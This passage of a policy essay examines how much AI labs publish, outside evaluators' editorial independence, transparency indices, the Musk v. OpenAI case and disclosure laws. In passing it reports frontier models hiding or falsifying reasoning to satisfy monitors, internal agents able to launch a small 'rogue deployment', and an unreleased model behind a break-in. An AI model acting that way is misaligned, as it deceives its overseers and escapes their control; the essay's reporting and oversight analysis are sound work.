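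Kwon's argument is a reason to act on job losses as well as publish research on them, but not a reason to publish less. The Charter's safety exception doesn't do much to justify publishing less either, since it is hard to see how a criminal could use an estimate of unemployment. OpenAI can better defend itself by pointing to the research it has published. In September 2025 it released GDPval, which compares AI models with experienced professionals in 44 occupations. The results are unlikely to have reassured workers in those occupations, but they also showed customers how good the models were.

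OpenAI had previously published less flattering economic research. In 2023, its researchers and a co-author estimated that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80% of American workers. This is consistent with Wired's account of a change but doesn't confirm it. Outsiders can't compare the unpublished drafts with the published papers, so they can't tell whether OpenAI suppressed sound work or rejected weak work.

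### What outside evaluators may publish

One way to deal with this is to let outsiders look at the evidence and publish their own conclusions. In September 2026, Dario Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said the evaluators should have "editorial independence".

In private, however, both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight* (2026). The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices would take secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish,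 Reuters says*, adds that both companies wanted strict control until at least October 5, by which time both had made their public statements. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

Both companies disputed parts of this. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to review and approve reports from new firms while those firms learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removes confidential details, and that evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

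Anthropic's rule that new firms need its permission to publish is hard to reconcile with "without editorial control". New evaluators will make mistakes, but Anthropic could correct those by commenting on drafts, without a veto. Its first embedded evaluator was Faculty, which belongs to the consultancy Accenture, and The Next Web reported that Anthropic pays Faculty. An evaluator that depends on Anthropic for both its fee and permission to publish is in a weak position to write something unwelcome.

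METR has obtained better terms. When it reviewed OpenAI's gpt-oss tests in 2025, it still had to submit its account for approval. By early 2026, it had agreements with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that gave the companies no right to approve its public report. METR accepts no payment for this work, though companies give it free use of their models.

| What METR reviewed | Did the company approve the report? | What the company could remove | What METR could tell readers |
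|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss (2025) | Yes | Anything, since it had to approve the text | That it had removed a reference at OpenAI's request |
| Internal AI agents at four companies (early 2026) | No | Non-public information about itself | Which redactions mattered most to the conclusions |
| How far AI speeds up research at Anthropic (autumn 2026) | No | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |

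Four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including unedited reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR wrote each company a private report, and the company decided which non-public information could appear in the public report. METR sent the companies a draft as a courtesy a week before publication and made minor changes in response to comments.

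METR acknowledged weaknesses in this arrangement. Any company could have withdrawn before approving the release of its information, so one with bad results could have dropped out without readers knowing. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it judged "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant", and tried not to invite comparisons between companies, partly because it needs to stay on good terms with them. No contract required these choices, but a lab can influence what an evaluator publishes because it can refuse the next evaluation.

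The companies choose which outsiders can test their models. In September 2026, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute. If this was the UK AI Security Institute, the refusal was not permanent, because the institute later tested Mythos 5.2 before its release.

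The autumn assessment at Anthropic came closest to what Amodei had promised. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team would get access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as information about computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. Instead, evaluators would see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto what they published.

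METR published the conclusions of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5, but wrote that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", the same reason it gives for not publishing capabilities research. Safety and capabilities research can hardly be separated here. How much AI is speeding up the development of more powerful AI is a fact about how Anthropic does its work, but it is also important for safety, because any speedup leaves people less time to prepare.

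Readers can lose information when a lab publishes less than it reports privately. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version that expressed less certainty. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean a factor of 1.3.

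Anthropic let METR publish that comparison and a sharper disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. So the redactions evidently weren't made just to hide unwelcome conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement, because they can't see most of the evidence behind it, and METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

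### Models that stay inside the lab

Outsiders can test a released model without the lab's permission. METR lists 15 evaluations of particular models or groups of models on its website, and did three of them with no company involvement, all on Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family. Outsiders can't do this with a model that a lab keeps for its own use. A lab normally publishes a system card when it releases a model, so a model it never releases may never get one.

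This became a pressing problem in 2026. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. The article, published on November 24, cited more than two dozen sources. Researchers said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Staff at both companies were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. Some feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

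The sources were anonymous, and worried employees are more likely than others to talk to a reporter. But neither company's reply contradicted the sources. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that it might hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the first stage of training a recent model to improve security.

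Anthropic is right that an internal model can do harm. Mills noted that an unreleased model was responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. METR's report on early 2026 also considered whether AI agents inside the four companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one but could not make it hard to shut down, and expected that to become more plausible within months.

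The public hears a lot about what these models can do. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems. Both companies readily announced these results. Information about the models' faults comes from risk reports, evaluators, incidents that outsiders notice, and sometimes employees who talk to reporters without permission.

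Employees are not a dependable source, because a company can discipline them for talking. In a 2024 letter quoted by Computer Weekly, current and former AI workers asked companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They argued that employees should "retain their freedom to report their concerns to the public" until such a process existed. Hinton, Bengio and Russell, who had all signed the 2001 letter in favour of free journals, also signed this one. Evaluators can't easily take the employees' place. METR (2026) explains that its staff may not use non-public information to comment on labs, and that only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, which they refer to by a codename.

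METR has proposed working with developers to give the public regular evidence about internal models. It wants them to examine whether the models misbehave, whether agents could get away with causing serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up the labs' own research. Some laws also require safety reports. A lab could go further and publish a system card for a model it does not intend to release, including the failure rates it would have to explain to customers if it did.

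The usual reasons for secrecy are weak for safety test results. Someone who reads that a model tried to deceive its monitors in 5% of tests can't use that number to build or steal the model. A few results would need care, such as a detailed account of how a model got past a particular safeguard. If a lab doesn't release a model because it can't control it, the lab's employees and everyone whose computers the model might reach are still at risk. They have more reason to want the test results than the customers of a model that passed.

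## How much the labs publish now

In its Charter, OpenAI said it was publishing "most of our AI research". Outsiders can't check whether a lab does this, because they can count the research it has published but only the lab could know how much it has done in total.

A rising number of papers is little evidence that a lab has become more open unless we also know how much research it finished. Suppose a lab finishes 120 research projects in one year and publishes 100 of them. Some years later it finishes 1,000 and publishes 200. Outsiders would see its output double and might praise it for becoming more open, though the share it publishes fell from 83% to 20%. This could easily happen in 2026, because AI is speeding up research inside the labs.

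It is also unclear what to include in the total. Researchers run many failed experiments for each paper they write, and a rival might pay a good deal to know which ideas don't work. But if every failed experiment counts, probably no lab or university has ever published most of its research. The word "most" makes more sense if the total includes only work researchers thought was worth writing up.

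Each year, a lab could report how many papers its staff proposed to publish, how many it approved, and whether it refused the others because of danger, competition or poor quality. It could do this without revealing the papers' contents, and a lab that reviews papers before publication should already have most of the numbers. The main weakness is that the count would miss any papers that researchers didn't propose because they expected a refusal. Medicine partly addresses a similar problem by having researchers register clinical trials before they start, so others can see when a trial has no published result. No major AI lab seems to offer anything like this, so outsiders have to use cruder measures.

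### Counting papers

In July 2026, John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor who studies how scientists do research, posted a preprint with colleagues about private AI companies worth more than $1 billion. He had publicly questioned Theranos's lack of peer-reviewed research in 2015, and he wondered whether AI companies were similar to the blood-testing start-up, which turned out to be fraudulent. The comparison is a little unfair, since anyone can try a chatbot and see roughly how well it works.

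Ioannidis and his colleagues looked at all 317 such companies that existed between 1998 and 2025. They counted the journal articles, conference papers, reviews and preprints on which a company researcher was a leading author, such as first author. They found 2,077, of which 1,389 were peer-reviewed and 688 were preprints, according to *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the study.

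More than half of the 317 companies had no qualifying papers. The top 5%, or about 16 companies, received over 90% of the citations, and OpenAI alone received nearly 40%. Together, the 317 companies produced about one in a thousand of the AI papers published in 2025.

OpenAI's share of citations reflects its past publishing more than its current publishing. Citations build up over years, so a company that published several famous papers and then stopped would still rank high. In the same study, only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had five or more qualifying papers.

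That is a strict test, though. Many of the 4,500 presumably aren't researchers, and someone who contributed to 20 papers without leading any wouldn't count. More than eight people at OpenAI may therefore publish research, but the figure suggests that very few build a career on leading published papers, as university scientists do.

The study also leaves out much of what AI companies release, including blog posts, technical reports, code and weights. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face said that start-ups move too fast for peer review, which can take months or years, so they publish on their blogs. Thinking Machines, which posts its research on its own blog, could appear to publish almost nothing by this measure. Ghosh thought that where a company publishes matters less than whether it releases enough for others to check its results and build on them.

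The sample excludes Google, Microsoft and Meta because they are publicly traded. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) found that Google and Microsoft had led all companies in publications and citations over the previous 13 years. The sample also probably includes many companies that use AI to sell something else and do little research of their own. A company with no research to report doesn't break a promise by not publishing. The study is therefore good evidence that most highly valued AI start-ups contribute little to the scientific literature, but weak evidence of how much of their research the leading labs publish.

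Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas offered a commercial explanation. Drug companies can patent a discovery and then publish it safely, but AI companies often gain little from disclosing theirs. Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta cited Google's 2017 Transformer paper as the classic warning. Google had patented parts of the technology, but nobody paid it for them.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) covers more than journal and conference papers, adding papers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own websites to those in a large public database. It counts 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, and classes 1,178 of them, about 12%, as work on safety and reliability. High-stakes areas such as persuasion and misinformation were the subject of 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' papers.

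This method is fairer to labs that publish on their own sites, but it can't show why a lab has published nothing on a topic. A lab with no papers on persuasion may never have studied the subject, or it may have withheld results it disliked.

Counting papers also gives a trivial paper the same weight as the Transformer paper. *Who is leading in AI?* partly corrected for this by checking which companies had developed the innovations used in the ten largest publicly documented language models. This is a better measure of a company's contribution to the field, but it can include only publicly described innovations, so it can't show how many important ones a company has kept secret.

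### Asking every company the same questions

Another approach is to ask about information that every lab must have, such as a model's size and the computing power used to train it, so that it is obvious when a lab leaves something out. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 such items. 34 of them cover the data, computing power and other resources that went into a company's main model, 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover how people use it and what the company does about misuse.

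Seven companies submitted their own reports. Wan and colleagues compiled reports for the other six from public information. They used an AI agent to help search and checked its findings by hand. They also gave the companies a chance to clarify their practices.

The average score in 2025 was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023, but the scores aren't directly comparable. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, explains that the team replaced many questions and made several others stricter. A company that disclosed the same information in 2024 and 2025 could therefore have scored lower in 2025.

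There are better signs of a real decline. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model, but in 2025 it didn't. Companies also became less willing to take part. Of those the team contacted, 74% agreed to submit a report in 2024 and 30% in 2025. The drop in participation probably lowered the scores too, because much of the improvement in 2024 came from information that companies first published in their reports.

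Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, how people use their models, and how that use affects the economy. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to measure its model's abilities. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether a model solved a test question or had already seen the answer.

OpenAI, Google, Amazon, xAI, Mistral and Midjourney scored zero on the items covering a model's size and architecture. OpenAI used to publish such details, and disclosed GPT-2's size even while it withheld the model.

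IBM scored 95, so a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. But IBM competes less directly with the makers of the most advanced models, so it presumably has fewer secrets worth keeping. xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concluded from this range that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, rather than on industry-wide incentives.

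Releasing weights doesn't guarantee a high score. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, although anyone can download the models that Wan and colleagues assessed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (August 2026) similarly found that none of 16 notable open releases came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. The 16 presumably did not include the Swiss model that Mozilla praised for releasing everything.

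The transparency index is a poor guide to whether a lab publishes most of its research, because many of its items have nothing to do with research. A company can gain points by publishing its terms of use or its whistleblower policy. The index is also getting old. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) covers models including OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5, and all three companies have since released several newer ones.

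The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published a more recent assessment, the *AI Safety Index*, in July 2026. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to June 3. The table shows the information-sharing grades of the eight companies that also appear in the transparency index, next to their results in that index.

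| Company | Transparency index, 2025 | Information sharing, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Down 5 points from 2024 | B+ |
| Google | Down 6 | B- (Google DeepMind) |
| OpenAI | Down 14 | B- |
| Meta | Down 29, to 31 | D+ |
| Alibaba | 26, first time scored | D |
| xAI | 14, first time scored | D |
| DeepSeek | 32, first time scored | D- |
| Mistral | Down 37 | D- |

The experts based the information-sharing grades on ten indicators. Several concern safety, such as whether a company reports serious incidents and is open about extreme risks. Others are about the instructions companies give their models and the rules they want the models to follow. Some are closer to politics, including whether a company endorsed a public statement on superintelligence in October 2025. None covers how a company trained its model or how much of its research it publishes.

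That explains why Anthropic came first despite its policy of keeping capabilities research secret, and why DeepSeek got a D- although it had released both R1's weights and a paper on how it trained the model. A researcher would learn far more from DeepSeek about how to build a similar model, but more from Anthropic about what could go wrong with a model. The grades suggest that the three leading American labs share more about safety than the other companies do.

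### OpenAI's releases of autumn 2026

OpenAI made two large releases after the experts finished collecting their evidence. On October 6 it released hundreds of AI-generated results in mathematics, according to *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, October 2026). Ioannidis and his colleagues had found only 2,077 papers from 317 companies over 28 years, so hundreds of results in a day could greatly change any count of what OpenAI publishes.

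In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Scott Aaronson described algorithms that multiply integers and compute the Fourier transform in very slightly fewer than n log n steps, where n is the size of the input. The Fourier transform, which computers use constantly, splits a signal such as a sound into its frequencies. Mathematicians had widely believed that n log n was the best possible for multiplication, according to a note on the algorithm that David Harvey wrote that month.

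On November 24 OpenAI went further and proved that, in the standard model of such calculations, the Fourier transform takes about n times the square root of log n operations, and no fewer. A million samples would take about 4.5 million operations instead of 20 million, ignoring constant factors, which may be large enough to cancel the gain in practice. Andreas Maier reported in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (December 2026) that the result came with a proof that a computer can check.

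In these cases OpenAI published what a model had produced. Mathematicians can check a proof or use an algorithm without knowing anything about the model that found it, so the publication is complete for them. But a faster way to multiply doesn't show AI researchers how to train a model that can discover one.

It is doubtful that these results help OpenAI keep its promise to publish "most of our AI research". In 2018 that phrase meant research on AI, whereas a theorem about multiplication is research done by AI. If OpenAI published ten thousand theorems but nothing about how it trains its models, it would be publishing none of the research the Charter described. The theorems would still count as public goods, since anyone can use them, so they fit the looser reading of the clause well.

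OpenAI's other release is closer to the research the Charter described. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, posted on November 22, OpenAI (2026) published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI tested its models on its own code, which they had not seen. It also wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

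METR, an outside group, soon used the record to calculate that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025 (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, November 2026). The usual formulas relating loss to computing power would suggest a slowdown. If a lab multiplies its computing power by the same factor every year, the part of the loss that training can remove shrinks by the same percentage each year. At 10% a year, it would go from 1 to 0.9 and then to 0.81, so each drop would be smaller than the one before.

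OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the data, which matter for safety and which nobody outside the company could have collected. But a record of loss shows how well training worked, not how OpenAI did it. The loss could have fallen faster because of better methods, better data or a much bigger computing budget.

Outsiders could begin to separate these causes if they knew how much computing power went into each model. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, argued on December 7 that AI companies could publish these figures almost immediately, since they already have them. She quoted Altman's recent remark that OpenAI wants "to really overcommunicate and be extremely transparent", and Amodei's statement in September that "the public deserves to know what is going on". A company can keep putting off a public incident-reporting system because it takes time to set up,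 but it doesn't have that excuse for these figures.

The companies would probably object that publishing how much computing power they use to train a model would help their rivals. Anthropic said in October that information about its computing power was commercially sensitive, and OpenAI left the figure out of its GPT-4 report in 2023. This is a fair reason to withhold the figure for a model that is still in training, but a much weaker one for GPT-4, which is now more than three years old.

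## Whether anyone can enforce these commitments

A lab that gives a weak reason for secrecy faces few consequences if nobody can make it publish. A public commitment could bind a lab in four ways, and different people could try to enforce it in each case.

| How the commitment might bind | Who could act | What they would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| As a contract | Someone who made an agreement with the lab | The lab agreed to publish in return for something, and didn't |
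| As a charity's legal purpose | A state attorney general, the charity's directors, perhaps a donor | Publishing was part of the purpose that the charity's money had to serve |
| As a statement to customers or investors | Regulators, or people who relied on the statement | It was false or misleading, and it mattered to a decision |
| Through reputation and staff pressure | Anyone | Nothing, but enough people have to care |

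A promise to the public is hard to enforce as a contract, because each side of a contract normally gives something, and a member of the public who reads OpenAI's Charter gives nothing in return. OpenAI's early investors and employees signed agreements that put the Charter first, but most of them gain when the company makes money, so they are unlikely to sue it for keeping its research secret.

At least one of OpenAI's contracts restricted it from open-sourcing a model. When Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in July 2019, it also got an exclusive one-year licence to commercialise one of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could not open-source that model during the year. A judge described this term in a 2026 ruling, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw). Microsoft could have sued if OpenAI had broken the term, but ordinary readers of the Charter could not have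 sued OpenAI for never releasing the model.

Charity law is more promising, because a non-profit still controls OpenAI. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) says that under Delaware law the attorney general represents the people a charity is meant to benefit, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charities that operate in that state. Either attorney general would have to show that OpenAI's directors had neglected its legal purpose, which barely mentions openness. The founding certificate said only that OpenAI would "seek to" open-source technology "when applicable", and OpenAI removed the words "open source" from its certificate in 2020.

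Donors can sometimes sue too. California once relied on its attorney general to enforce charitable trusts, but in 1964 its highest court also let people with a special interest in a charity sue. In a 2005 case, a donor had paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles, on certain conditions. The university argued that only the attorney general could enforce them, but the court disagreed. A donor still has to show that the gift was for a specific purpose, so the Charter is of little use to someone who gave money before OpenAI wrote it.

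To win a fraud case in California, a person must show that someone knowingly made a false statement to get them to rely on it, and that they reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. A broken promise counts only if the person who made it never meant to keep it. The Charter's forecast that OpenAI would publish less is therefore unlikely to support a claim. Its statement that OpenAI publishes "most of our AI research" today carries more legal risk, because it is a factual claim and may have become false, though OpenAI could reply that "today" meant 2018. A ChatGPT subscriber would also struggle to show that they signed up because of the statement. An investor who bought shares because of a similar statement might have a better case, but investors often profit from secrecy, which could make a loss harder to prove.

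Public pressure has worked best so far. Google DeepMind promised to release AlphaFold 3 after more than 500 people signed a protest letter. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending its non-profit's control of the business, but it dropped the plan the following May. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, a campaign whose leaders include a former OpenAI employee, thanked former staff, other advocates and the two attorneys general for improving the outcome. It is hard to say how much the advocates would have achieved without the attorneys general, who could have gone to court.

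Pressure also depends on people knowing what a lab has withheld. Scientists could see that the AlphaFold 3 paper had come out without its code, but they could not have petitioned for a paper they didn't know existed.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk tried nearly all the legal routes. He sued OpenAI and its leaders in state court in February 2024, withdrew the case in June, and sued again in federal court that August. In its request to end the case without a trial, OpenAI (2025) counted 26 claims. The court had already dismissed several of them, including breach of an express contract and false advertising. It let Musk argue that an implied contract existed, but he dropped that claim in October 2025 and instead argued unjust enrichment, meaning that OpenAI had unfairly kept a benefit at his expense.

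That left charity law at the centre of the case. Musk had given OpenAI about $38 million, and he testified that he did so on the conditions that it be open source and remain a non-profit. OpenAI answered that there was no such agreement and that he had given the money for its general purposes, which does not create a trust. Its tax filings and audited accounts reported no donations with such restrictions.

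OpenAI also argued that Musk had not really been its donor, because much of his money went through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at firms such as Vanguard and Fidelity. The firm takes legal ownership of a gift, the donor gets an immediate tax deduction, and the firm later passes the money to a charity the donor suggests. OpenAI said Musk had given up any legal interest in the money when he put it into these funds.

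On January 15, 2026, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft fail to scuttle Musk's US claims over for-profit conversion* (2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected both arguments as grounds for ending the case. She found that Musk could sue because he had advised the funds to pay OpenAI and they had done so. She also thought his conditions could create a trust even though they matched what OpenAI already was, just as a gift to a hospital "to support medical research" can create one although hospitals already do research. Whether Musk had attached the conditions was a question for the trial. Ten months earlier, she had called the existence of a trust "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

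Musk's evidence seems weaker on openness than on the non-profit structure. In November 2017, after assuring Musk that he wanted to keep the non-profit, Greg Brockman wrote privately that if OpenAI became a company three months later, "then it was a lie". There is no equally damaging note about open source. Musk had also agreed in the January 2016 emails that OpenAI would become less open, and he kept giving it $5 million a quarter until sometime in 2017.

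But Musk was not alone in expecting openness. In March 2018 Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about its commercial plans. He could not imagine that they had funded "an open effort" so that OpenAI could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back". Microsoft later became a defendant in Musk's lawsuit, but Scott wrote this almost six years before Musk first sued. His remark is therefore useful evidence of how an informed outsider understood OpenAI at the time, though it doesn't show that any donor had made openness a condition of their funding.

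In closing arguments at the three-week trial in Oakland, California, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo said OpenAI had failed to open-source its technology as its "founding charter" required, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. He presumably meant the 2015 certificate, because the 2018 Charter does not mention open source. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy said Musk had given his money without conditions, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

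On May 18, 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. They were an advisory jury, so the judge could have decided differently, but she accepted their finding the same day and dismissed his claims (AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026)).

OpenAI won the case, but the court never decided whether the company had promised to open-source its technology or had broken such a promise. The Decoder (2026) reported that the jurors answered only the questions about timing on their verdict form.

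Almost anyone who sued over a gradual loss of openness would have the same difficulty with the deadline as Musk. He generally had three years to sue, so it mattered whether he knew, or should have known, about the alleged wrong before August 2021. In September 2020 he had publicly written that Microsoft's exclusive licence for GPT-3 seemed like "the opposite of open". The first withheld paper is little evidence of a broken promise, but a plaintiff who waits for a clear pattern may miss the deadline. OpenAI announced in March 2023 that it was withholding details of GPT-4, partly because of competition. If the same limit applied, a private claim about that decision would have expired in March 2026.

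Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California (Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). By early December there was no public report of a ruling. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult because the jury had decided a question of fact, namely when the time to sue ran out, and she thought substantial evidence supported its answer.

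A successful appeal would probably only revive the case, leaving the main questions undecided. Even a complete victory would not have required OpenAI to publish more research. Musk wanted up to $150 billion paid to OpenAI's non-profit, Altman and Brockman removed, and the for-profit business dismantled. A new board might have chosen to publish more.

### What the attorneys general secured

The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who have the clearest power to enforce OpenAI's purpose, chose to negotiate. Rob Bonta of California declined to join Musk's suit, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. In October 2025 he and Kathy Jennings of Delaware agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring in return for a list of commitments. OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, which can make profits for its shareholders but also has a stated public purpose. The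 non-profit kept the sole power to appoint the corporation's directors.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) has 28 numbered terms, none of which requires OpenAI to publish research, code or weights. It does require the company to publish the Charter as a description of the principles it will use to carry out its mission. Under Delaware's terms, the company is also to use those principles. Because of these terms, and because OpenAI can end the California agreement only with the attorney general's written consent, it is hard to argue that Altman's new principles of April 2026 replaced the Charter.

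The publication clause may therefore have more legal support now than it had in 2018. Bonta could take a dispute over the agreement to a San Francisco court. He would have to persuade the judge that the company must follow the Charter, not just display it, and that the clause requires papers, not just some kind of public good. OpenAI would have good replies on both points. Not For Private Gain focuses mainly on the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safer project. It argues that this promise would legally bind the company only if it were in the company's certificate of incorporation, which it is not.

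The attorneys general also left the non-profit's mission as stated in its current certificate, so the 2020 change stands. A coalition had petitioned Bonta about that change in April 2025. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) said the petition contained "serious misconceptions".

The term most directly about research gives the non-profit access to the company's advanced research when it reasonably needs it, but any arrangement for this must "preserve the value of the intellectual property". This condition sensibly protects a charity whose wealth is mostly a stake in the company. It also treats research as property that could lose value if others had it, whereas the Charter had treated it as something to give away.

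On safety and security issues, a stricter rule requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. This rule seems to apply when OpenAI withholds a paper because it is dangerous, but the directors may be free to consider profit when it withholds one to stay ahead of a rival. OpenAI would then face a stricter test if it called a commercial secret a safety measure than if it admitted the commercial motive. The rule might also help someone argue for publishing a safety finding that other labs urgently need. But OpenAI has not said publicly what it counts as a safety and security issue, as Not For Private Gain (2026) pointed out in September.

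The non-profit's safety committee can stop OpenAI from releasing a model. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified at the Musk trial that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice. The terms don't give it a similar power to order the release of a paper.

OpenAI must also report publicly at least once a year on progress toward its mission, so its first report was due around the end of October 2026. The agreement doesn't say what the report must cover. Not For Private Gain suggested eight topics, including the safety committee's role in the Hugging Face break-in, but not how much research the company publishes. The report would be an obvious place to disclose how many of its staff's proposed papers OpenAI refused to publish.

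### What the law requires instead

Governments have begun to require AI companies to disclose some safety information, but not research in general. In May 2024, 16 AI companies made voluntary safety commitments at a summit in Seoul. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, gave similar commitments legal force. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and to publish a report with each new frontier model.

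New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law. In the European Union, companies can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act.

| | What companies publish | What they may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024) | How they are carrying out their safety commitments | Anything that would increase risk, or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society |
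| SB 53 (2025) | A safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model | What they must redact to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey other laws |
| RAISE Act (as New York's legislature first passed it in 2025) | A safety protocol | What they must redact to protect public safety, trade secrets or privacy, or to obey other laws |
| EU code of practice (2025) | Summaries of their safety framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce serious risks | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information |

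All four name commercial secrecy as a reason to withhold information, which the Charter does not. This makes companies' reasons easier to check, because a lab whose only permitted excuse is safety will be tempted to describe every secret as a safety risk. Under SB 53, a company that redacts something must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the full text for five years. Readers should then be able to tell whether the company is protecting a trade secret or avoiding a security risk, which they could not do with the details missing from OpenAI's GPT-4 report.

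SB 53 gives labs a broader exception for commercial secrets than the Seoul commitments do. Suppose a lab finds that its safeguards fail in 5% of tests, and explaining why would reveal something valuable about how it trains its models. Under the Seoul commitments, the lab has to weigh its commercial loss against the benefit to society, and should publish the explanation if the failure is serious enough. It is also supposed to share what it can't publish with trusted bodies such as its government. Under SB 53, the lab can redact the explanation if that is necessary to protect a trade secret, however much the public would gain from it. The Seoul test is better for the public, but no court will apply it, whereas California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53.

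SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or about how they manage those risks. To challenge such a statement, an official no longer has to find a customer or investor who relied on it. The ban would not cover a false claim about how much research a lab publishes.

None of these rules would make a lab publish a harmless efficiency method, or release its code or weights. OpenAI has called for a federal framework that builds on the state laws and requires a government body to evaluate the most capable models (OpenAI). The government would then learn more about what models can do, but this would not bring back the kind of publishing that the Charter described.

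A lab may commit to less when its commitments are enforceable. OpenAI can face penalties under SB 53 if it breaks the framework it publishes to comply with the law. In May 2026 it published a new framework for this purpose, separate from its older Preparedness Framework. Not For Private Gain called the new one watered-down. The older framework commits OpenAI to work with outside testers, but under the new one OpenAI only "may solicit and obtain input". The new framework also mostly leaves out models that OpenAI uses internally, which the older one covers.

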